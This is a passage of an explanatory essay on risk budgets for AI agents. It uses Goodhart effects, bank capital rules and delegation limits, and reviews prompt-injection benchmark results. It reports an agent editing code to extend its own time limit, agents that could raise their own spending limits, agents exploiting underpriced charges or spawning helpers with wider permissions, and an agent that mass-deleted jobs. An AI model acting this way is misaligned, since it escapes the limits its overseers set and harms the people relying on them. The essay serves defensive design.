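Suppose every action has a true risk of 1. The owner can't measure this exactly, and charges 0.5 against the budget for half of the available actions and 1.5 for the other half. The average charge is 1, which matches the true risk. With a budget of 10, an agent that takes actions as they come takes about ten and creates a total risk of about 10, as the owner intended.

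An agent that wants to take as many actions as possible will choose only those charged at 0.5. It can take 20 of them, which creates a risk of 20, but the ledger shows total charges of exactly 10, so nothing looks wrong.

More generally, if action $i$ has a true risk of $r_i$, then

$$\sum_i r_i = \sum_i \frac{r_i}{c_i}\, c_i \le B \max_i \frac{r_i}{c_i}.$$

The true risk can therefore reach the budget multiplied by the largest factor by which the risk of any available action is underestimated, which is 2 here. This limit doesn't depend on the average error, so estimates that are correct on average give no protection.

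Smaller errors in the charges do less damage. If the two charges were 0.9 and 1.1, the agent could take 11 actions at the lower charge instead of 20. The damage also depends on how many lower-charge actions are available. If there are only eight at 0.5, they use 4 units, and the other 6 units cover four actions at 1.5, so the total risk is 12. An agent with one task and one way of doing it can't choose actions by their charge.

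The result also depends on how much effort goes into choosing. If the agent picks underpriced actions more often than chance, but not always, the risk lies somewhere in between:

| Share of the agent's actions that are underpriced | Average charge | Number of actions | True risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 0.75 | about 13 | about 13 |
| 90% | 0.60 | about 17 | about 17 |
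| 100% | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |

The last few steps do the most harm, so a more capable agent can make an old price list much less safe. Another agent can also do the choosing for the one that spends the budget, like the parent agent in section 5 that forwards only dangerous requests.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones. The 20 actions with low charges are an example of the regressional kind, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. When true risks also vary, a low charge partly reflects a low risk and partly an underestimate. Suppose true risks average 5, errors average 0, and both follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Actions with an estimated risk of 3 then have an average true risk of 4.

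*Embedded Agency* says this form seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The owner would charge 4 for an estimate of 3. In the example with 20 actions, an owner who knew that all actions were equally risky would charge 1 for each, and the agent would have nothing to exploit. But to make the correction, the owner must know how much the true risks vary and how large the errors are. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. An agent that knows more than its owner about a particular action can still find the errors that remain after the correction.

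Rare, very large errors in a measure are worse than frequent small ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top-scoring options. If the boiler firm's safety scores had errors of this second kind, the actions that looked safest would mostly be ones whose scores were badly wrong.

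In an extremal Goodhart effect, optimisation pushes a measure outside the range where anyone checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The boiler firm might set its charge for an email when the office agent sends 20 a day, each to a customer who is expecting it. If chasing late payments by email turns out to use little of the budget, the agent might send 5,000 emails in an hour. Mail providers could then start treating everything from the firm as spam, a harm that would not have appeared at 20 emails a day.

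Causal Goodhart effects come from acting on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose the firm's records show fewer complaints about emails that staff copied to a supervisor. The owner tells the agent to copy the supervisor on every email, and halves the charge for emails. But staff had copied the supervisor mainly when they were already being careful. The new rule doesn't make the agent careful, and the supervisor soon stops reading the emails. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from training language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

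The adversarial kind involves someone whose goals differ from the owner's, such as a manipulated agent that presents a non-refundable payment as refundable. It also includes the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The boiler firm could make the same mistake by giving its agent extra budget for every security problem it fixes. To get more budget, the agent could then create problems and fix them, for example by granting access that nobody needs and withdrawing it an hour later.

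*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expected no adversarial effects in its experiments because the models of 2022 weren't capable enough to manipulate their scores deliberately. It warned that its results might no longer hold once models could do this.

### Moving risk to where nobody counts it

An agent can also stay within budget by taking risks that aren't counted against it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the same problem among employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. Schools that pay teachers by test results, for instance, may get better results but less of what the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be better than paying for only the measurable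 tasks.

A tighter budget can therefore increase an agent's total risk. Suppose the office agent has five jobs. Confirming a job's details with the customer has a charge of 2 and a true risk of 2. Searching other customers' files for the answer has a charge of only 1, but it adds a privacy risk of 3 that the budget doesn't count, so its true risk is 4. Confirming gives slightly better results, so with a budget of 10 the agent confirms all five jobs and creates a risk of 10. If the owner cuts the budget to 5, the agent can finish all five jobs only by searching the files. The ledger then shows a risk of 5, but the true risk is 20.

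Halving the budget has doubled the risk. The owner could avoid this by counting file searches against the budget or forbidding them.

### How agents behave under limits

In experiments, language-model agents respond very differently to a limit, and some barely take it into account. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* that allowing web-search agents more tool calls didn't by itself improve their results, because the agents didn't keep track of how much budget they had. Showing them a running count helped, and may also have helped Ye and Tan's coding agents.

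Other agents have tried to change the limit. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) built *The AI Scientist*, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. When an experiment ran over its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found a similar weakness in agents that could raise their own spending limits. Keeping the ledger and the limit where the agent can't edit them fixes this, but it doesn't address wrong charges.

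Agents also differ in whether they take the actions a budget allows. In Chen's live test, some models always made a deletion that the budget allowed, while another often didn't. A firm that replaces one model with another may therefore get a very different level of risk from the same budget and charges.

None of these experiments tested whether agents seek out actions whose budget charge is too low. A fairly easy test would be to give an agent several equally good ways to finish a task, lower the charge for one at random, and see how quickly the agent switches to it.

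### Operators who loosen the budget

Manheim and Garrabrant link adversarial effects to Campbell's law, which holds that the more decisions depend on a number, the more people corrupt it. For an agent's budget, these people include the operator, because a refusal annoys the operator immediately, while the harm it might have prevented is rare and may fall on someone else.

The simplest way to loosen a budget is to raise it. An operator who adds 10% after each refusal more than doubles the budget after eight refusals, though no single increase looks large. The Census Bureau also raised its privacy budget in steps, but for better reasons.

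Resetting the budget has the same effect as increasing it. If the budget runs out at noon and the operator restarts the count, the agent has two daily budgets that day. A reset is harder to spot in the records than an increase, since each count stays within its limit.

Misclassifying an action so that it uses less of the budget is even harder to notice. An email that commits the boiler firm to a three-year contract could go into the ledger as routine correspondence. Mohammadi's registry stops agents from choosing their own labels, but the person who writes its rules may also be responsible for how much work the agent gets done. Section 4 described how much damage false labels can do.

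An operator can do all this in good faith. Most refusals of ordinary work are mistakes, so each correction seems reasonable. But operators hear about charges that are too high, because those block work, and rarely about charges that are too low. If they correct only the errors they hear about, the charges will steadily fall.

### Bank capital as a risk budget

Banks have worked under a single risk budget since 1988, and the results are well documented. A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital for each loan, based on its risk. Capital is therefore the budget, and each loan's requirement is charged against it, although the bank can use the same capital again once the borrower repays.

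The charge depends on a risk weight. International rules now require Tier 1 capital to be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, before extra buffers. A loan of 1 million euros needs 60,000 euros of capital at a weight of 100%, and 30,000 at 50%. A bank that can justify a lower weight can therefore lend more with the same capital.

The first international agreement, Basel I, sorted assets into a few groups with weights from 0 to 100%. All loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so banks needed as much capital for a loan to a very safe firm as for a loan to a risky one. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use supervisor-approved models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default, and those estimates determined the weights.

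*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) examined Germany, where large banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. One bank's loan to a firm might come under the new rules while another bank's loan to the same firm was still under the old ones. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the firm would default in the next year, but only the first could reduce its capital requirement with a low estimate.

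The first bank's estimates were systematically lower, even for the same firm in the same year. For loans under the new rules, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. For example, if a bank predicted that 1% of a group of firms would default, an error of that size would mean that 1.5 to 2% did. These loans had lower risk weights than the others, but more defaults and larger losses.

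The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk even though it didn't show up in the estimates they gave to regulators. They might instead have charged more because they had more market power over those borrowers. Behn and colleagues tested this using the way the rules set risk weights. A small cut in the estimated default rate lowers the risk weight a lot for safe borrowers but much less for risky ones. The underestimates were much larger for the safe borrowers, where they saved the most capital, and market power alone wouldn't easily explain that.

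The problem was also worse where banks had more discretion. The gap between risk weights and actual losses was larger under an advanced version of the system, which let banks estimate the chance of default, how much they would lose in a default, and how much the borrower would owe by then. Under a simpler version, banks estimated only the chance of default and the regulator supplied the other figures.

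Banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that didn't. This is the same pattern as in the example of the 20 low-charge actions, but across a national banking system. Lower charges let the banks lend more within the same budget, and they made more of the loans with the lowest charges relative to their risk. The study covers one country up to 2012, and supervisors have since changed the rules, but it is the best evidence here of what people do when they help to set the charges for their own risk budget.

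Risk weights can also change the risks they measure. Behn and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Viral Acharya about securities backed by home mortgages. Low risk weights led so many banks to hold these securities that a fall in their value could threaten the whole financial system. Weights that were right when few banks held the securities therefore became too low.

### A limit without weights

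Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks had borrowed heavily while their risk-weighted capital ratios looked strong, according to BIS's *Basel III leverage ratio framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements. Regulators responded by adding a second limit, the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights:

$$\text{leverage ratio} = \frac{\text{Tier 1 capital}}{\text{total exposure}} \ge 3\%.$$

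Total exposure includes loans, derivatives and some commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. Under the Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* standard, banks generally can't use collateral or guarantees to reduce it. The standard calls the leverage ratio a "backstop" to the risk-weighted rules, which still apply.

The table shows how much a bank with 6 million euros of Tier 1 capital could lend under the two minimum requirements, ignoring buffers:

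| Average risk weight | Most lending under the 6% rule alone | Most lending with the leverage ratio as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100 million | 100 million |
| 50% | 200 million | 200 million |
| 20% | 500 million | 200 million |

Lowering the weights below 50% no longer helps the bank. A similar rule would work for the agent that found 20 actions whose risk was underestimated. If the owner also limited it to 12 actions of any kind, its true risk couldn't exceed 12. An agent that took actions as they came would still complete its usual ten.

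The drawback of the unweighted limit is that it treats safe and risky assets alike. In the last row of the table, the bank can replace safe loans with risky ones until its average weight reaches 50% without needing any more capital. This matters more when the leverage ratio, which was meant as a backstop, is the tighter of the two limits. A Basel Committee study found that the leverage ratio was the tightest requirement for 59% of banks in Europe and 25% in the Americas, according to *Whose leverage ratio is it anyway?*, a commentary on Risk.net.

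Banks can also work around the leverage ratio. The Basel Committee tells supervisors to watch for deals structured to make total exposure look smaller, such as those that move assets off the balance sheet. An unweighted measure removes the incentive to understate risk, but someone still has to decide which exposures to count.

### The dispute over perplexity

A recent proposal to limit AI capability met the same objections, although it sets a ceiling rather than a budget. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities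 for pacing the frontier* that perplexity doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game, and that limiting it alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, according to a Chinese report by IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The report gives nearly equal prediction losses for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, 0.904 and 0.902, but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside the first stage of training, as Mint's *Explained* reports. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers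 could game the limit, and add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company changes its training method. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because auditors would probably notice blatant cases and developers could improve the standard over time.

### Higher charges

The most reliable protection against underpricing is to charge each action at least its true risk. The worst underpricing factor is then at most 1, so the budget again limits the agent's total true risk, however hard the agent searches for underpriced actions.

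Raising every charge to make up for those that are too low means the budget covers less ordinary work. In the example with charges of 0.5 and 1.5, the owner doesn't know which actions are undercharged, but could add 0.5 to every charge. The agent that seeks out actions with low charges could then take only ten, at 1 each. But an agent that takes actions as they come would be charged 1.5 on average and could take fewer than seven, down from ten. Doubling every charge would also limit the first agent to ten actions, but would leave the second with only five.

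Higher charges also give the agent more reason to use routes that have no charge. An owner who raises the charge for sending data but leaves reading it uncharged may get the same result as in the five jobs above.

Fewer categories can help when the owner's estimates are poor. Suppose half the actions have a true risk of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. If the owner charges 1 for every action, an agent with a budget of 10 that prefers the riskier actions can take ten of them and create a risk of 15. Detailed charges would limit the risk to 10 if they were accurate, but if they understated some risks by half, the agent could take only those actions and create a risk of 20. Behn and colleagues similarly favour simpler rules for banks because regulators can enforce them more easily.

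### Audits

It is much easier to audit whether an action went into the right category than whether the charge for that category is high enough. If operators or agents misclassify 5% of actions, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one misclassified action. At five minutes per action, a reviewer could check the sample in five hours.

Checking the charge itself takes far more cases because harm is rare. A risk of 0.2% requires about 1,500 cases (Section 5), so a clean audit of 100 actions is weak evidence that the charge is right, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

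The German study suggests it is better to compare the official estimate with what people do when their own money or time is at stake. The banks' interest rates revealed risks that their models had left out. The boiler firm's owner could look for actions that have a low charge but that staff always double-check. It would also help to compare how two departments classify the same action, particularly if only one has a tight budget.

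The auditor should not need the agent's output to earn a bonus or meet a deadline. A small firm would probably have to pay an outsider, which could easily cost more than the agent saves.

### Changing the charges

The owner uses the agent's choices as evidence when repricing actions. If one kind of action grows from half of the agent's actions to nearly all of them while its tasks stay the same, the charge for that action may be too low. The agent may also have found a better way of working, so the owner has to look at the actions before raising the charge.

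The owner corrects an error in the charges only after the agent has exploited it. In the example with 20 low-charge actions, the agent has created twice the intended risk before the owner has anything to notice. Once the owner raises that charge, the agent will move to whichever action now has a charge furthest below its actual risk. If the owner takes a month to find each error and the agent takes a day to find the next, the agent will be exploiting some error nearly all the time.

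Frequent changes to the charges also make the agent harder to rely on, since a task that fitted the budget last week may not fit it now. Ethereum's developers face this problem each time they reprice gas, because existing programs depend on the old prices. Bank regulation has gone through many rounds of rule changes and adaptation by banks. Behn and colleagues quote the economist Edward Kane, who wrote in 1977 that controls and market adaptation "chase each other round and round".

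## Does enforcement need a single number?

Enforcement needs a running total that the agent can't alter, but a system can keep several such totals almost as easily as one. Many of the benefits of a single budget come from having a budget at all. Unlike separate budgets, a single budget makes whatever the agent doesn't use on one kind of action available for another.

### What several counters can do

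Access control determines whether an action is allowed. Mohammadi points out that a budget can block an allowed action because it would make the total too high. If the boiler firm's office agent is allowed to give refunds, only a total can stop it at the fiftieth. But a count of refunds is enough for that, so the total doesn't need to include emails.

Extra counters take almost no time to check. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) gives every coding agent six budgets. A check takes about 0.65 microseconds, while a call to a language model typically takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds.

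Good programming matters more than the number of budgets. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets. It finds that a correctly written ordinary counter enforces the cap as well as a budget that the programming language prevents the program from copying.

Lost messages can cause agents to exceed any of these budgets. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a parent agent that may make two payments and allows each of two workers to make one. The second worker pays. The first sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the system treats the payment as failed and lets the second worker make another. The first worker's original payment then goes through, bringing the total to three.

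Waiting longer before returning the money doesn't solve this, because the system still can't tell a failed payment from a slow one. Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps the charge in place until the payment service proves that the payment didn't happen and can't happen later. The protocol works for a list of budgets at once.

### Passing a budget to a subagent

With one budget, attenuation means that a child's number is no larger than its parent's. With several, it means that no entry in the child's list is larger than the same entry in the parent's:

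$$b_{\text{child},k} \le b_{\text{parent},k} \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The children's budgets together must also fit within the parent's in every entry. Talluri and colleagues give an example with three subagents:

| | Rounds of work | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Total given to subagents | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |

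The parent's own use has to fit as well. Here the parent keeps 340,000 tokens but has no rounds of work left to use them in.

Under a single-number budget, an agent can create a helper with authority the agent itself lacks. Suppose the boiler firm's records agent, which may not pay anyone, has a budget of 100 units and creates a helper with 20. If the helper has a payment tool and payments use one unit per 10 dollars, it can pay out 200 dollars, even though its budget is smaller than the records agent's. A separate budget for payments would prevent this, because the records agent's payment budget is zero, so the helper's must be too.

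Even with separate budgets, an agent can create a helper with wider permissions than its own. The payments agent might be allowed to pay only approved suppliers, but create a helper with a smaller payment budget and permission to pay anyone. Zhu and Wang therefore require the helper's permissions to be no wider than those of the agent that created it, including the purpose, the recipients and the expiry date. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* similarly narrows permissions, budget and time together.

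Once permissions narrow in this way, a single budget no longer has the blind spot. *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend themselves, lends each subagent part of its parent's "fuel". It refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel and requires each subagent's permissions to lie within its parent's. The records agent could give its helper 20 units, but not a payment tool that it lacks itself.

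*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also passes any requirement for human approval to subagents, so an agent can't avoid review by handing off the task. The system intervened on 94.8% of events that broke its rules, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. A spending cap doesn't prevent an agent from using its whole budget without producing anything durable, so once an agent has used much of its budget this way, the system restricts it to saving a draft, a checkpoint or a partial result.

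### The six limits of Bounded Agents

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* combines narrowing permissions with six limits:

- how many times agents may delegate in a chain
- the total "blast radius", a score for how much damage the agent's access could cause
- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- combinations of actions across different domains
- computing cost

Some of the six limits are budgets that actions use up, such as blast radius, and others are ceilings, such as data sensitivity. Software outside the model tracks all six, and none can increase as authority is delegated down a chain.

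An agent's scope consists of the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use, plus a list of banned combinations of actions. When a parent delegates to a subagent, the system combines the parent's scope with the one for the subagent's role. If $A$ stands for the permitted types of action and $X$ for the bans, then

$$A_{\text{child}} = A_{\text{parent}} \cap A_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{child}} = X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

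Resources and classes of data follow the same rule as types of action. The subagent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes and is subject to every ban in either scope.

Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from parent to child down a chain. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and has a blast score no higher than its remaining budget. The scope can't grow down the chain. Neither can the remaining budget, because each child's limit is no higher than its parent's, and everything the parent has already used counts against the child's limit.

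Without that last condition, a child could take actions that its parent no longer can. Suppose a parent has a limit of 1.2 and has used 0.7, which leaves 0.5. It can no longer open a customer record, which scores 0.72 in Muruaga's example. The default limit for its child is 70% of the parent's, or 0.84. If the child inherits the 0.7 already used, it has 0.14 left, enough only for a calendar entry. If its count started at zero, it could open the customer record.

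The theorem covers one chain at a time, so two children of the same parent also need a limit on their combined use, such as Ye and Tan's conservation rule.

Even this design contains exchange rates, because its blast score weights the number of people or systems an action affects at 0.4, irreversibility at 0.4 and data sensitivity at 0.2. Sending an outside email scores 0.78, slightly more than a customer record. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the email would score 0.71 and the record 0.79, reversing their order.

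### Harmless alone, harmful together

Reading a confidential file and sending an outside email may each be acceptable, but an agent that does both can leak the file. Muruaga's system keeps a history of the session and refuses any action that would complete a banned pair of actions.

No budget with fixed charges can enforce this rule without also restricting harmless actions. Let $r$ be the charge for reading a file, $e$ the charge for an email and $B$ the budget. If the agent may read two files or send two emails, then

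$$2r \le B \quad \text{and} \quad 2e \le B, \quad \text{so} \quad r + e \le B.$$

The budget must therefore also allow one file read and one email. Using several budgets doesn't help, because the same argument applies to each. A system could deduct more for an email sent after the agent has read a file, but it would then need the same record of the agent's past actions as a ban on such emails.

Banning pairs of actions isn't always enough. An agent could read a file, copy it into an internal document and send that document to a colleague without completing a banned pair. Muruaga's system can also ban longer sequences like this one. If every harmful outcome requires at least one banned pair, and the system checks actions one at a time, no series of allowed actions can produce a harmful outcome.

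Muruaga ran one set of tests with InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. In another set, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly into 609 runs of AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack. This tested the controls as if the attacker had already taken over the model.

| Attack | Success without the controls | Success with them |
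| --- | --- | --- |
| Data theft, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data or money out, AgentDojo | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destruction, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most direct harm still got through because it required only one permitted action. In InjecAgent, removing one pair of actions from the ban list let 39.9% of data thefts succeed. Of the 18 attacks that got past the controls in AgentDojo, 14 used the same type of action as the user's real task, and 4 succeeded because nobody had banned reading followed by deleting.

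The controls also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions automatically. The drop was largest in banking, where completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under automatic refusal.

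These tests support banning combinations, but they don't show that six limits work better than one. Muruaga attributes the blocked AgentDojo attacks to banned combinations, approvals and a check against the user's declared task, not to the six limits. In a separate test, a limit of two did block a third bank transfer, but a simple counter could do that.

The history also covers only one session, so an agent can read a file in one session and email its contents in the next. Similarly, a privacy budget that resets each day lets privacy losses build up over many days.

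### Two hundred deletions in 90 seconds

*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), a talk on the work of Anthropic's software-testing infrastructure team, describes an agent that was cleaning up computing jobs it thought nobody needed. One step in its search returned nothing, which left the search with no filter, so the agent selected every job. It deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting around 20 engineers. Some of the jobs were long training runs whose progress may not have been saved.

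The agent had permission to delete jobs because it was using a human operator's access token. Removing that permission would have prevented the accident, but a person would then have had to do every legitimate deletion. Malhotra proposes a budget based on four questions: how much the agent can do, how fast, what it can undo by itself, and who will notice.

After the accident, a neighbouring team limited deletions to a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource and each namespace (a separate area of the system). Only people can override the limit. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions.

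One count of all deletions could have stopped it too. Separate counts let the team set a generous limit where an agent tidies up its own jobs and a strict one where it might delete other people's. But the counts refill, so they limit how fast damage happens rather than the total. At 30 deletions an hour, an agent could still delete 200 jobs in about seven hours if nobody noticed, so Malhotra's team also alerts a person when an agent's overall activity looks unusual.

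Malhotra would let agents take other actions only if mistakes would be easy to notice, and would leave the rest to people. For example, an agent may turn a skipped software test back on, because a mistake would produce an obvious error. Only a person may skip a test, because a real bug could then go through while every check passes. If skipping a test just used up more of the agent's budget, the agent could still do it occasionally, so the rule reserves that action for people.

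All these limits depend on an identity that the agent can't change. If an agent could choose its own name, it could use up its allowance and then get a new one by renaming itself. A program outside the agent therefore labels every action with the agent's identity, and any jobs the agent creates inherit the label.

### When one total hides the serious mistakes

The most direct evidence against a single budget comes from a different kind of test, where the budget is a permitted error rate. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate fields in an agent's actions, such as the recipient and text of an email. It may be fine for an outside document to influence the text, but an attacker who changes the recipient can steal the contents.

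In their data, about 12% of fields were targets, such as recipients and account numbers. If a system allows errors in 1% of all fields, and they all occur in the targets, the error rate there is

$$\frac{1\%}{0.12} \approx 8\%.$$

In one InjecAgent test with a 10% overall budget, the system let through errors in only 2.9% of all fields, but those included every target field under attack. Giving risky fields more weight didn't reliably fix the problem. Each method with a single threshold either exceeded a 1% limit on target errors, by as much as 20 points, or cut task completion to 0.4% on one model. Separate limits kept target errors between 0.0% and 0.3%.

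When the system could replace suspicious values with trusted ones, separate limits prevented more attacks than a single limit, but agents completed fewer tasks. Attacks succeeded in 0.0% of cases with separate limits and 6.0% with a single limit, while agents completed 25.2% and 35.0% of tasks respectively. Rahman and colleagues calculated these results from recorded runs, so the agents could not look for another way to finish a blocked task.

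### Using the worst score

A system can also summarise several measurements in one number without letting a good result make up for a bad one. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Control Quality Score for military agents, which is the lowest of six scores between 0 and 1. The six include how well agents respond to corrections, how recently they updated their operator and how much of an irreversibility budget remains.

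In an invented example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. They start with a score of 0.92. An enemy then feeds them false sensor data, and one drone only partly obeys an order to ignore it. The six scores become 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.00. The lowest is 0.58, so the system permits only reversible actions. Under the same thresholds, the average of 0.78 would have led only to closer monitoring.

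The minimum depends only on the lowest of the six scores. It would still be 0.58 if the other five were perfect, so it doesn't capture the combined effect of two scores falling together, although Sahoo suggests it does. An operator would have to look at all six scores to know how many things had gone wrong.

Using the minimum score also helps an attacker who wants to stop the agents from working, because lowering any one score can trigger restrictions. Sahoo calls this attack "denial-of-governance" and suggests hiding the exact thresholds and varying them at random.

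Bhati's autonomy budget for software agents has a similar structure. A plan has to fit separate budgets for money, risk and human attention. Suppose the boiler firm's owner has an hour a day for reviews, and each takes five minutes. Reviewing 40 emails in one day would take 200 minutes, so a plan that required this would be unacceptable however little money or risk it involved.

### The case for exchange

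Separate limits can stop useful work while plenty of the total budget remains. Suppose the boiler firm can accept an expected loss of $100 a day from parts orders, refunds and emergency call-outs. It could set one budget of $100, or separate limits of $40 for parts, $30 for refunds and $30 for call-outs.

| Day | Parts | Refunds | Call-outs | Total needed | Completed with separate limits | Completed with one budget |
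| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold snap | 70 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Faulty valves | 20 | 60 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Ordinary day | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Over the first two days, separate limits block 60 units of work while 80 units of budget go unused. To avoid blocking any work, the firm would need separate limits of 70, 60 and 20, which together would allow 150 units of expected loss in a single day. A single budget of 100 a day would allow all the work. The losses are all in money and fall on the same firm, so the owner has little reason to limit them separately.

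A single unit also allows many agents to use the same price for risk. At 5 dollars a unit, each agent can tell whether its next action is worth the charge without knowing what the others are doing. Separate budgets can have separate prices, as Ethereum's data and computation do, but agents then have to keep track of every price.

Totals are also easier to compare than separate counts. If an agent used 300 units last month and 450 this month, the owner can see that it took more risk, provided the charges are right. If the owner knows only that it made fewer payments but read more files, it may be unclear whether the risk went up.

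A single budget for six kinds of harm takes as many numbers to set as six separate budgets, because it needs five exchange rates and a total. Its advantage is that a specialist can set the exchange rates once for many owners, who then choose only the total, as senders do with Ethereum's gas limit. This is a strong argument for using a single budget in small firms, which have no time to set six limits for every agent, as long as the specialist's rates suit them.

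Agents that share a budget must stay in contact with the ledger. If two agents lose contact when one unit remains, each may treat that unit as available. Zhu and Wang show that agents can keep working safely while disconnected only if each already has its own share, which may then go unused. This problem affects a single budget as much as a list of budgets.

### Combining bans and budgets

A hybrid can allow trade-offs between harms where they help and prevent them elsewhere. The owner first bans actions that no amount of unused budget should permit, then sets separate budgets for harms that shouldn't be traded against each other. Similar harms share one budget. Banerjee and Raju likewise say that an organisation must check whether a use of AI is permitted before setting risk budgets, since the EU AI Act prohibits some uses outright.

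Bank capital suggests how to choose the groups. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) explain that capital can cover many kinds of loss because both are measured in money and later income can make up a loss. They argue that an agent's risk needs a list or set of values rather than a single number, because nothing can cover irreversible harm the way capital covers losses. Their proof that only prevention works against such harm assumes that review can't catch an irreversible action in time. That assumption fits a system that sends emails immediately, but not one that holds each email until someone has read it.

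For the boiler firm, overpayments, refunds and wasted parts can share a budget, because the firm pays for all of them and can earn the money back. Leaked customer records need their own budget, because the customers suffer much of the harm. The office agent's limits might look like this:

| Group | Limit | What can share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned | never | sending door codes outside the firm; deleting the last backup |
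| Money | 100 units of expected loss a day | parts, refunds, call-outs |
| Customer data | 50 records a day sent outside the firm | exports, emails, reports |
| Hard-to-reverse changes | 2 a day | contracts, account closures |

On a quiet day with 80 units of the money budget left, the agent still can't send a 51st record or close a third account. On the day of the faulty valves, it can give more refunds with any of that budget it doesn't need for parts. The firm would also need the narrowing rules for subagents and a ban on combinations such as reading a confidential file and emailing an outsider.

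Groups can also be too small to certify separately. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of fields containing passwords and other credentials in each test split, but needed at least 99 to certify an error rate of 1%. They combined these fields with targets and commands in one high-risk group, which had enough data. The guarantee then covers only the group as a whole. If credentials made up 5% of it, a 1% error rate for the group could still allow errors in 20% of the credentials.

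Some transfers between groups may be worth allowing if the owner makes them deliberately. Zhu and Wang forbid exchange between budgets unless someone separately authorises a conversion, so that "a dollar cannot silently substitute for a risk unit". For instance, the boiler firm's owner could permit 20 extra customer records for one insurance claim without creating a standing exchange rate.

An owner can also add a scalar budget on top of the separate ones. Sahoo's eight drones each have an irreversibility budget of 5, or 40 in total, but the group may use only 25. Any drone can use its full 5, but not all eight can. The same structure would work for unlike risks if the owner set exchange rates between them, and mistakes in those rates would do less damage than in a design with only one budget. A rate that was too high would block some useful work, while one that was too low would still leave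 the bans and separate budgets in force.

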